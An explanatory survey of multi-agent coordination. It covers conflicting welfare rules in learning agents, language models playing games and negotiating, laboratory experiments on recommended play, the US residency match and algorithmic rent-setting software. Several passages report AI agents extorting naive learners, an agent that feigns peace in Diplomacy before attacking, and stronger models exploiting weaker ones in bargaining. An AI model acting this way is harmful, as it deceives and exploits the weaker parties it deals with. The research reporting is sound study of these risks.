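Agents with different rules scored 0.12 under one assignment of the rules and 0.92 when the rules were swapped, probably because the rules conflict only when each favours the agent that holds it. If the player who gains less from the shared coin takes a private one to make the outcome more equal, a utilitarian partner may treat this as defection and punish it. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that served an impartial welfare function. When the rules are swapped, each agent asks for less than the other is willing to give.

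Owners can also end up with conflicting agents without having chosen different rules. The second training method, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function and makes an agent consider how its behaviour will change what the other learns. In Bach or Stravinsky, separate LOLA runs reached different Pareto-optimal outcomes, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Even under the first method, some agents trained to maximise the sum learned to meet at Stravinsky instead. The researchers discarded those runs, so accidental disagreement would probably be more common in practice than in their results.

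### Agents that accept several rules

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a "norm-adaptive" agent, which has a list of rules it accepts. If it sees that the other agent is following a different rule from that list, it redraws its own rule from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that it still judges to be defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, norm-adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent accepted both rules, and to 0.91 when the first did.

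Flexibility has a price, however. Suppose two flexible agents in Bach or Stravinsky redraw until they agree, with equal chances for each rule. They are equally likely to settle on either concert, so their owners can expect about 3 and 1.5. But if player 2's agent accepts only equality, player 1's flexible agent ends up at Stravinsky. Leaving aside the first few rounds, the owners face this choice when they build their agents:

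| | Player 2's agent accepts both rules | Player 2's agent accepts only equality |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent accepts both rules | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1's agent accepts only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, because each owner wants a rigid agent if the other's is flexible and a flexible one if the other's is rigid. Norm-adaptive agents can settle a disagreement about concerts, but their owners then have the same kind of disagreement about which rules to allow.

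Stastny and colleagues argue that better design cannot fully remove this trade-off. Suppose each agent insists on the equilibrium it prefers. Player 1's agent is then departing from the Stravinsky equilibrium, so it can't get more than the 2 it would get there. Player 2's agent is departing from the Bach equilibrium, so it can't get more than 1. An agent that reliably did better against such opponents would no longer be playing an equilibrium strategy, and others could exploit it. DiGiovanni and colleagues' method can guarantee at most these same payoffs, 2 and 1, to programs that read each other's code.

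Agents that punish too readily can do much worse than that. In Bach or Stravinsky, each player hurts the other most by going to their own favourite concert. If each agent treats the other's choice as an offence and punishes it forever, they go to different concerts in every later round and neither gets anything.

### Choosing a welfare function out of self-interest

An owner who cares only about its own payoff may still want its agent to maximise something else. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, study agents that act as leaders, each choosing the strategy that would maximise its welfare function if the other player then gave the best selfish reply. When both agents choose this way, the paper calls the resulting pair of strategies a welfare equilibrium. An agent whose welfare function is its own payoff behaves like the committed player described earlier, except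 that it has not actually made the other player wait.

In Levi and colleagues' version of chicken, two selfish leaders crash every time because each goes straight, expecting the other to swerve. Both drivers get −100 if they crash and 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1.

Egalitarian leaders do far better. If a driver always swerved, the other would go straight, and the lower payoff would be −1. The egalitarian leader therefore goes straight about one time in 100, just often enough to make swerving a best reply. When both drivers do this, they average about −0.01 each and crash about once in 10,000 rounds.

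The same rule doesn't work in every game. In a symmetric Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of 2 and 1, the two concerts are equally good for the worst-off player, so two egalitarians have no way to choose between them. Levi and colleagues also try a "fairness" function, which minimises the difference between the payoffs. Under it, both agents randomise and get an equal average payoff of 0.67, but each would get 1 by going to the other's favourite concert.

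The Tandem game gives the clearest reason for a selfish owner to build an unselfish agent. Player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 a number y, both between −2 and 3. Player 1 gets 2x − (x + y)² and player 2 gets 2y − (x + y)². Player 2's best reply to any x is y = 1 − x. A selfish player 1 who expects that reply expects a payoff of 2x − 1, and so chooses the maximum, x = 3. If player 2 reasons the same way, y is also 3 and each player gets 6 − 36 = −30.

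| | Player 2 selfish | Player 2 egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 selfish | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| Player 1 egalitarian | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gets more by using the egalitarian welfare function, whichever function player 2 uses. It gets −11.24 instead of −30 in one case and 0 instead of −6.24 in the other. The researchers restricted the permitted range to make the calculation manageable, and this affects the size of the losses but not the advantage of the egalitarian function.

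### Fair to equals, selfish to learners

An agent usually won't know in advance which welfare function will serve it best. Levi and colleagues therefore let it search among three: its own payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, and the fairness function. The agent tries them in a batch of 100 training runs and records its own final payoff from each run. For every run in the next batch, it draws one earlier run for each function and adopts the function whose run gave it the highest payoff.

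The researchers tested this search in the game of chicken. When two searching agents met, both learned to reject the selfish function and used a mixture of the other two, which avoided the crash. Against a naive learner, which only adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff given what the other is doing now, the searching agent kept only the selfish function and went straight. It got 1, the highest payoff in the game, and the learner got −1.

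The search always scores a welfare function by the agent's own payoff. The agent is fair to an equal because two selfish leaders would crash. A naive learner does badly in this experiment because it reliably swerves, so the agent loses nothing by treating it unfairly. Fair play between two sophisticated agents is therefore poor evidence of how either would treat a weaker party, such as a small firm with a simple pricing program.

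The loss can be large. In a separate experiment, without the search, Levi and colleagues had a selfish leader play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 100 trials, the leader averaged −0.73 and the learner −1.98. Relative to permanent mutual defection, the leader gained 1.27 and the learner 0.02. Their combined payoff was −2.71, compared with −2 for steady mutual cooperation. Levi and colleagues suggest that, on average, the leader had learned a form of the extortion that Press and Dyson described.

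The leader knew the learner's payoffs and current strategy, which an agent in a real market might not. The search over welfare functions also needs many fresh encounters, because the agents' strategies reset after each episode. A large platform that meets thousands of similar customers might come close to those conditions, but a firm negotiating a single contract would not.

### Language models in games with several equilibria

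Researchers have begun to use language models to study the same problems, since these models can play a game from a written description without special training. For an early benchmark, *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) adapted Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. In their version, the points a country earns each year equal its supply centres minus its military units. Everyone can score more by disarming, but a disarmed country can easily lose its supply centres to others.

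Mukobi and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their game has efficient equilibria that favour different players. Two neighbours can each reach the same unclaimed province, and giving it to either one is an equilibrium because the other players will punish anyone who breaks the arrangement. In the full game, they had each model play all seven countries in five games and measured Nash welfare over ten game years. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than random play, but several weaker models did not.

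The models that disarmed were easy to exploit. The researchers added a player that behaved peacefully until the others had few units left, attacked using a policy trained for ordinary Diplomacy, and then disarmed to collect points. Even one such player profited. The victims kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long after the attack began. Each estimate of exploitability comes from a single game per set of attackers, so the exact amounts are uncertain. A single model played every country in the welfare tests, so those results provide little evidence about models with different ideas of a fair settlement.

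Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired different models in a version of Bach or Stravinsky where player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football. They tested all 12 ordered pairings of four open models of up to 72 billion parameters, with 50 rounds per game and ten repetitions. When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings met at the opera in most or all rounds. This outcome favoured whichever model was player A, even though player B had information showing that football would give it a higher payoff.

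This looks like a convention that favours whoever is player A, but the opera was also the first option listed. If the order of the options explains the result, whoever writes the prompt is selecting the equilibrium, perhaps without realising it. When the models reasoned step by step, coordination became less reliable in most of their games against their own copies, as player B began to press for football. These are older models, and stronger ones that reason before every move may not follow the convention.

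Models from different developers also behave differently in games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Coordination scores were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size did. Cooperation rates also changed between versions, rising from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's models and falling from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models. An owner who installs an update may therefore change how its agent treats others without intending to.

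### Mediators that the agents choose themselves

Separate owners could agree on a mediator instead of hoping that their agents' habits match. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let language models design one. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. Each player proposed a mediator, and the players voted for every proposal they approved of. Each then decided whether to delegate to the winner. This mediator has more power than one that only recommends actions, because it acts for everyone who delegates. Its full plan is public, so it can commit to cooperating only when everyone delegates.

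In another version, the models proposed and voted on contracts that required payments between players for particular actions. On the scale used below, universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with a longer history of past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with each partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
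| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated owners switching to whichever models earned the most. The scores for repetition, mediators and contracts then all rose to at least 0.99. Selfish owners can therefore have good reason to keep using these arrangements.

The averages combine unequal results from different models. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.87 when it reasoned first, while the older GPT-4o averaged 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, though that figure is quite uncertain. All four games were also easy in one important respect, because full cooperation gives every player the same payoff. The models had to find a way to reach an agreed outcome but did not have to argue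 over which outcome was fair.

### Agents that argue about fairness or differ in strength

Agents that all want to support cooperation can still disagree about norms. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short text that everyone can read. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or take it all, and a language model works out what that player's text implies for the recipient. In a tournament of nine strategies, always sharing and always taking finished in the last two places. But two of the more discriminating strategies took from each other, each punishing the other for following a norm meant to protect cooperation. One refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters, including players who share with everybody. The other refuses to share with anyone who would take from those generous players.

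Discussion may help agents with different norms reach fairer outcomes. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two language-model agents negotiate over hospital beds, ventilators and other resources for eight patients. One agent received documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory. The other either received no such guidance or was told to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. After three rounds, the final allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. The agent with the framework moderated a biased partner but did not fully convert it. It also did not consistently maximise its own framework's measure, so an owner who gives an agent a welfare function in words can't assume that the agent will pursue it.

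Bargaining experiments suggest that stronger models can take advantage of weaker ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average of 83.35 as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini in a repeated-offer version of the ultimatum game, and that it consistently outperformed its opponents in a resource-exchange game. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) finds that language models accept most of the offers they receive, while people make concessions out of a sense of fairness. Accepting offers readily helps the two sides agree but gives the other side little reason to offer more. That fits the results of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), where models bargaining as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks reached agreement easily but rarely found deals that were both efficient and fairly divided.

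## Laboratory experiments with people who are told what to play or are pressed to give way

In theory, a mediator can get two players to play any correlated equilibrium, even one that is bad for both, because neither gains by disobeying alone. This assumes that each player expects the other to obey and cares only about their own payoff. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people, mostly students, to play small games in which each player receives a recommendation.

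### Recommendations that would help both players

*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) used a version of chicken in which both players get 39 if both swerve and 3 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 9 and the other gets 48. In the equilibrium where players randomise independently, each averages 21. In the experiment, a quarter of the time both players received a recommendation to swerve. The rest of the time, one was advised to swerve and the other to go straight, with each player equally likely to get either role. If everyone followed the recommendations, each player would average 31.1, the highest equal payoff that any correlated equilibrium allows.

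People followed roughly 80% of the recommendations. They earned well above the Nash benchmark, but less than they would have if everyone had always obeyed. One reason may be that the plan gives a player told to swerve an expected payoff of exactly 21 from either action, so the slightest suspicion that the other player will back down makes going straight more attractive. The mediator's best plan in the earlier game of chicken also left a player told to swerve indifferent between the two actions. Maximising the total payoff makes some of the obedience constraints hold with equality, so some players gain nothing by obeying.

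To find out why people disobeyed, Cason and Sharma had some of them play against robots that always followed recommendations. People then followed the recommendations too, even when the robot's earnings went to another person. It therefore seems that they had disobeyed because they were unsure what the other player would do, not because they were concerned about the other player's payoff.

Because those recommendations raised everyone's expected payoff, the experiment couldn't show whether people would follow a harmful plan. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested that with 192 people, most of them students at the University of Pittsburgh. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. If both players swerved, they got 7 each, and if both went straight, they got nothing. If only one swerved, that player got 3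 and the other got 9. Each person received recommendations from only one of four plans, and the researchers announced the probabilities behind them.

| Plan | Equilibrium? | Average payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Followed by chance | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve a third of the time; otherwise one goes straight | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| One always goes straight and the other swerves | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
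| Both go straight a fifth of the time; otherwise one does | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both swerve 80% of the time; otherwise one goes straight | No | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The "by chance" column shows how often players would match their recommendations if they ignored them and randomised as in the Nash equilibrium. Without recommendations, people averaged 5.39, almost exactly the Nash prediction of 5.40.

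The last plan would have paid the most if players had followed it, but a player told to swerve could gain about 1.4 by going straight instead. Players learned to ignore the plan, so they weren't simply obeying to please the researchers.

The third plan uses the same probabilities as the one that gave the drivers their lowest total in the earlier game of chicken. It is an equilibrium, and if everyone had followed it, the average payoff would have fallen from 5.39 to 4.80. It fell only to 5.18, because people followed the recommendations little more often than chance would predict. Once many players ignored them, the others had almost no reason to obey either. Under this plan, Duffy and Feltovich found no relation between how often people obeyed and how well they did.

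The helpful plans also had less effect than the obedience rates suggest, because a plan works only when both players follow it. Under the first plan, both did so in 53% of cases, and the average payoff rose by 0.06, about 6% of the possible gain. The second plan had a smaller possible gain but achieved more than 40% of it. A planner who expects some disobedience might therefore do better with a simpler plan than with the one that would give the highest total payoff if both players obeyed. However, the differences in average payoff between the plans were not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence about obedience than about welfare.

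### When the recommendation favours somebody

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that focal points work much less well when the players prefer different outcomes. In one of their games, two players chose X or Y, with X the more prominent label, and earned money only if they matched. Most pairs matched when either match paid both players 5. In another version, matching on X paid 5 to player 1 and 5.1 to player 2, and matching on Y reversed those amounts. This difference of 0.1 eliminated most of the success. The players now preferred different labels, and only player 2 preferred the prominent one.

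An explicit recommendation influences players more than a label does. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) tested recommendations with 288 people in Istanbul, using six games like the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. In each game, one player earned more than the other if they coordinated, and neither earned anything if they didn't. A computer picked the favoured player at random, with equal chances. The last column comes from later rounds in which one of the two players had chosen to ask for recommendations.

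| Payoffs: favoured player, other player | Favoured player obeyed | Other player obeyed | Other player obeyed when one had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | 92% | 84% | 95% |
| 13, 7 | 87% | 79% | 98% |
| 10, 4 | 94% | 67% | 86% |
| 7, 1 | 91% | 58% | 81% |
| 10, 1 | 87% | 47% | 50% |
| 13, 1 | 92% | 41% | 47% |

Anbarcı and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Call the favoured player's payoff M and the other player's n. The other player values the recommended outcome at

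n − α(M − n),

where α measures how much that player minds being behind. If refusing leaves both players with nothing, the player obeys only when α is at most n/(M − n). This limit is 7/3 for payoffs of 10 and 7, but only 1/12 for payoffs of 13 and 1. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, player 2 would accept Bach only if their α were at most 1/3.

Some of the refusals could also have been selfish. A player who refuses to give way wins the larger payoff if the favoured player backs down. With payoffs of 13 and 1, about 8% of favoured players did back down in the rounds where everyone received recommendations. Refusing was therefore worth about 1.08 on average, compared with 0.92 for obeying. A player who cared only about money and guessed those odds correctly would have refused.

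The rounds in which a player had asked for recommendations give stronger evidence that people care about inequality. With payoffs of 10 and 1, favoured players obeyed 98% of the time in these rounds, so a disadvantaged player could expect about 0.98 from obeying and 0.18 from refusing. Half of the disadvantaged players still refused. Some may have misjudged the odds, but they had already played nine rounds with recommendations.

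Refusals lowered both players' average payoffs, although the recommendations still helped. With payoffs of 13 and 1, pairs would have coordinated about 42% of the time if the two players decided independently, and averaged about 3 each. This compares with 7 each if both always obeyed and 0.93 each in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise.

### A recommender that keeps favouring the same player

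The coin in Istanbul gave both players the same chance of being favoured, whereas a partisan mediator would favour the same person repeatedly. In *Fairness versus efficiency*, Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017) tested an arrangement of that kind with 216 people in Munich. In each of 30 rounds, two players decided separately whether to volunteer for a task. A volunteer always got 5. A player who didn't volunteer got 10 if the other did, and nothing otherwise.

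One group received no recommendations. In a second group, the recommendations named each player as the volunteer half the time. In a third, they named player 2 in 27 of the 30 rounds, and both players knew the odds.

| Recommendations | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.14 | 5.48 | 5.31 |
| Even-handed | 6.11 | 6.23 | 6.17 |
| Favouring player 1 | 7.00 | 4.98 | 5.99 |

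People followed 79% of the even-handed recommendations and 75% of the biased ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Compared with the even-handed recommendations, the biased ones raised player 1's average payoff by 0.89 and lowered player 2's by 1.25. A biased recommender could therefore shift a good deal of payoff from one player to the other and still be followed almost as often.

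Kurz and colleagues describe the biased recommendations as a Pareto improvement over having none, because player 2 averaged 4.98 with them, close to the Nash prediction of 5. But player 2 averaged 5.48 in the rounds played without recommendations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a real loss.

The favoured players disobeyed more often than the disadvantaged ones, following about 69% of their recommendations compared with about 82%. Volunteering guaranteed 5, but a favoured player who relied on the other to volunteer could end up with nothing. Only 61% of the favoured players thought that most or all of the others would follow their recommendations, compared with 75% of those in the same role under the even-handed plan. Favoured players who doubted that the others would comply followed their own recommendations only 41% of the time. They expected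 more resistance to the unfair plan than they would have met.

This tolerance of bias roughly fits the Istanbul results. In Munich, a volunteer got 5 while the other player got 10. In Istanbul, disadvantaged players obeyed 67% of the time for payoffs of 10 and 4, and 84% of the time for 10 and 7, so a rate of about 80% in Munich is not surprising. People may care more about the difference in each round's payoffs than about who is favoured over the long run. However, the players in Munich saw no results until the end, so player 2 could not see the other player earning more as the rounds went on. The researchers had also set the odds, and Kurz and colleagues suggest that people might resist more if another participant had set them.

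People who keep meeting the same partner may not need a mediator, because they can take turns, which strangers who meet only once can't do. Kurz and colleagues note that subjects in *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2017) took turns when they played repeatedly with the same person.

### Advice from someone with a stake in the result

Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties*, gave the adviser a stake in the result. Two players had to make the same choice to earn anything. If both chose option a, they got 6 each and the adviser got nothing. If both chose b, all three got 5. If both chose a third option, the players got 4 each and the adviser got nothing.

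| Source of the advice to choose b | Players who chose b | Pairs who both chose b |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 61% | 33% |
| The third person, who gains from b | 63% | 31% |
| A student with no stake | 81% | 75% |

The same advice had almost no effect when it came from the person who would profit, but a clear effect when it came from a neutral student. In this game the advice also served the general welfare, because b had the highest total and gave everyone the same amount. An honest utilitarian may therefore struggle to persuade people if she also benefits from her recommendation, and a partisan may succeed by passing for neutral.

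The evidence is modest, because only 32 players received each kind of advice and the difference between 63% and 81% was barely significant on a one-sided test. In another sequence, 18 people played first without advice and then with the interested adviser, and 83% of them chose b in the second round. Distrust of an interested adviser may therefore depend on what people have just experienced.

An AI system that recommended play to many people would face similar doubts. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), a theoretical paper about platforms that don't know their users' payoffs, points out that people may ignore a recommendation that suits them individually once they consider how others will respond to their own recommendations. In Istanbul, a computer gave the recommendations, but it only passed on the result of a random draw. People may react differently to a system that has worked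 out a plan for them, especially if they suspect that it serves its owner.

### People against extortionate programs

A player who uses one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma puts pressure on the opponent to give way without recommending a move. In 2014 Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested whether people would give in by having each participant play against a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. A generous program lets its opponent do at least as well as itself and bears more of the loss when the two don't fully cooperate.

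The extortionate programs earned more than each of the people they played. But people refused to cooperate fully with them, even though refusing reduced their own earnings, and the extortionate programs earned less than the generous ones.

Refusal works because it reduces the extortioner's payoff more than the opponent's, three times as much with the factor of 3 used earlier. By cooperating less, the opponent loses about 0.24 a round but can bring the extortioner's average down from 3.73 to 3, the same as under steady mutual cooperation.

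A later experiment, reported by Zhijian Wang and colleagues in 2016, found less resistance. Extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had experience, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up earning more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Refusing to cooperate can teach or punish another person, but it makes less sense against a program that won't change, and people seem to have recognised this given enough time.

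### How far refusal would protect anyone outside the laboratory

Refusing an unfair outcome cost little in these experiments. In the Istanbul game with payoffs of 13 and 1, a player who refused gave up at most one Turkish lira, when lunch in the university cafeteria cost between 6 and 10. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the same refusals at any stakes, because multiplying both payoffs by a thousand leaves n/(M − n) unchanged. But someone who would turn down one lira to stop a stranger getting 13 might well accept 1,000, even if the stranger got 13,000. The games also had only two or three actions, whereas people in a large market may not know what others received or which other equilibria were possible, so they may not realise that there is anything to refuse.

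Software agents may not resist at all. An agent that maximises its own expected payoff has an α of zero, so if it expects the other side to hold firm, it will accept any positive amount, however much the other side gets. The naive learners in Levi and colleagues' game of chicken gave way in this way. A developer could build an agent that refuses very unequal outcomes, but each refusal would cost its owner money unless the other side responded with better terms.

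## Matching and pricing systems that choose outcomes for real participants

Laboratory games have known payoffs and small prizes. Two American systems use algorithms to help settle outcomes that matter much more to the people involved. One places new doctors in hospitals, and the other recommends rents to competing landlords. The theory of multiple equilibria closely fits the system for doctors but only partly fits the one for landlords.

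### Two stable ways to place the same doctors

New doctors in the United States train in hospital jobs called residencies. After interviews, applicants and residency programs rank each other, and a clearinghouse, the National Resident Matching Program, uses an algorithm to fill about 20,000 jobs a year. As Roth and Peranson explain in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), the clearinghouse dates from the early 1950s. Before that, hospitals had competed to sign students earlier and earlier, until they were typically signing them two years before the job began.

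The clearinghouse looks for a stable matching, in which nobody has a partner they didn't list, and no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have. There can be more than one. Suppose two hospitals have one job each:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| Doctor 2 | Hospital B | Hospital A |
| Hospital A | Doctor 2 | Doctor 1 |
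| Hospital B | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |

Sending doctor 1 to hospital A and doctor 2 to hospital B gives both doctors their first choice, so neither wants to move and the matching is stable. Swapping the doctors is also stable, because both hospitals then get their first choice and neither wants to change. Stability differs slightly from Nash equilibrium because it rules out gains for a doctor and a hospital acting together. That suits hiring, where nobody can change jobs without the new employer's consent.

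David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for finding stable matchings in 1962. In one version, each doctor applies to their favourite hospital. A hospital with one job holds the best application it has received and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and this continues until no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply. In the example, doctor 1 applies to A, doctor 2 applies to B, and both get their favourite jobs. If the hospitals make the offers instead, A gets its favourite, doctor 2, and B gets its favourite, doctor 1. Gale and Shapley proved that when the doctors propose, every doctor gets the best job they could have in any stable matching. The same holds for the hospitals when they propose.

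The doctors can counter this by misreporting their preferences. If the hospitals propose and doctor 1 lists only hospital A, doctor 1 rejects B's offer. B then makes an offer to doctor 2, who drops A for B, and A makes an offer to doctor 1, so both doctors get their first choice. But a doctor who shortens the list too much may end up with no job, and few doctors know enough about everyone else's preferences to judge how short a list is safe. When doctors propose, ranking honestly is always their best strategy, at least in a market without complications such as couples. Hospitals can still gain by misreporting.

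### The dispute over who proposes

The original procedure mostly had the hospitals propose. Applicants proposed in parts of a later stage, which fixed problems caused by special requests, such as couples wanting jobs near each other. A 1995 debate in *Academic Medicine* was about whether the procedure unreasonably favoured employers and whether applicants could game it. Student groups, one of them working with Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group, called for a new algorithm or more accurate advice to applicants.

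The clearinghouse's board commissioned a redesign that autumn. Roth and Peranson built a version in which applicants propose, and compared it with the old one by running both on the lists from five past years.

| Year | Applicants | Placed differently | Did better under the new version | Did better under the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
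| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Over the five years, the choice affected 91 of about 111,000 applicants, or roughly one in 1,200. For 52 of them, the difference was one place on their list. The old version was better for 26 applicants because couples and linked jobs can leave a market with no matching that is best for every applicant. In thoracic surgery, which had no such complications, the new version would have given four applicants better placements over five years and left the rest unchanged.

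Changing the order in which the new algorithm processed applicants usually made no difference, but in one year's data it changed the placements of 12 people out of 22,937. That was almost as many as the 14 people affected that year by changing which side proposed.

Roth and Peranson attribute the small numbers to the cost of interviews. A doctor can match only with a hospital where they have interviewed, and each doctor interviews at few. They show that the stable matchings become nearly identical as such a market grows, provided each applicant still has only a few interviews. If applicants could easily consider every job, the operator might have far more power over the outcome.

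The count relies on the lists people submitted under the old system, which is a weakness if people shortened them to get a better match. In the two-doctor example, once doctor 1 shortens their list, both versions produce the same matching, so the conflict disappears from the data. Roth and Peranson argue that the lists were close enough to sincere, because very few applicants could have gained by shortening them.

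The stakes were therefore small for applicants as a group but could be large for the few people affected. In the debate over the redesign, many argued that a doctor might care a great deal about living in Seattle rather than Miami, while a hospital might barely distinguish its 7th choice from its 17th. Ranked lists can't be used to compare different people's payoffs in this way, because they don't record how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. The argument contributed to the board's unanimous decision to adopt the new version, which it first used in March 1998.

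### When the players' gain is somebody else's loss

Doctors and hospitals are both participants in the match. But when landlords use software to set rents, the renters aren't players, so a rule that maximises the players' total payoff leaves out the renters' welfare.

Suppose two landlords compete for 20 renters. All 20 would pay $1,000 a month, and 18 of them would pay $1,100. Each occupied apartment costs its landlord $400 a month to run. The landlords split the renters evenly if they charge the same rent. If their rents differ, the renters willing to pay the most take the cheaper apartments first. The table lists monthly profits, with landlord 1's first.

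| Rents | 10 apartments each | 12 apartments each |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,000 | 6,000, 6,000 | 6,000, 6,000 |
| Landlord 1 charges $1,000, landlord 2 charges $1,100 | 6,000, 5,600 | 7,200, 4,200 |
| Both charge $1,100 | 6,300, 6,300 | 6,300, 6,300 |

If each landlord has 10 apartments, there are two equilibria, one where both charge $1,000 and one where both charge $1,100, because a landlord who undercuts has too little room for extra tenants. Software could move the landlords to the higher rent just by recommending it to both. If each has 12 apartments, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a recommendation alone isn't enough to get both to charge the higher rent. The landlords would also need repeated dealings, a commitment, or a mistaken belief that undercutting wouldn't be profitable.

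In both versions, the higher rent raises the landlords' combined profit by $600 and leaves neither worse off, so it is a Pareto improvement among the players. But the 18 renters who stay pay $1,800 more in total, and two others leave. If the renters count too, total welfare falls by at least $1,200. Guaranteeing each landlord a minimum payoff would not help the renters.

### Better forecasts or coordinated rents

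RealPage sells the leading rent-setting programs in the United States. Its software estimates supply and demand for a building and recommends rents to the manager. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that it is used for about 4.2 million apartments, a tenth of all rentals in metropolitan areas. They used surveys, press releases and social media to work out which managers had adopted such software and when, then studied buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

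Rents might rise because the software forecasts demand better, or because it sets prices as if the landlords were a single firm. The two explanations predict different patterns.

| | Users' rents and occupancy in a recession, compared with non-users | Users' rents and occupancy where more neighbours use the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasting | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Both move in the same direction |
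| Coordination | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |
| What the data show | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

The recession results are strong evidence of better forecasting, which helped renters at the time. The neighbourhood results suggest coordination, although local differences in costs could also explain them.

To separate these explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities respond to prices. They found that a typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3.3% of its renters. If every building in the data did the same, the loss would be only about 1.3%, because fewer renters would have somewhere cheaper to go. Landlords who maximise their joint profit therefore charge more than landlords who compete. For both the joint-profit model and the competitive model, the researchers subtracted the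 predicted profit margin from the actual rents to infer the landlords' costs. They then checked which set of costs was less related to factors that should affect margins but not costs.

From 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximisation fitted better than competition among users of the same program. The test statistics were 2.93 for RealPage's program and 2.67 for its main rival, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. After RealPage bought the rival in 2017, the test no longer clearly favoured full coordination over competition. This may be because the two programs still ran separately.

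Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination cost about $25 a month per apartment in 2019. They give a national total of $105 million a month and $1.5 billion a year, though twelve times the monthly figure is only about $1.26 billion. They reached the total by applying an average from ten cities to the whole country. They think the total is probably too low, because other landlords may raise rents when users of the software do.

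The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated the cost at $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. This estimate does not independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's findings, because the council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its figures for renters' responses from an earlier version of their paper and uses them to calculate what coordination would cost.

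Other economists expect the gains from coordination to be small. According to a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that nearly full buildings don't have room for many of a rival's tenants, so their owners have less competition to suppress. The same shortage of space makes the higher rent an equilibrium in the 10-apartment example.

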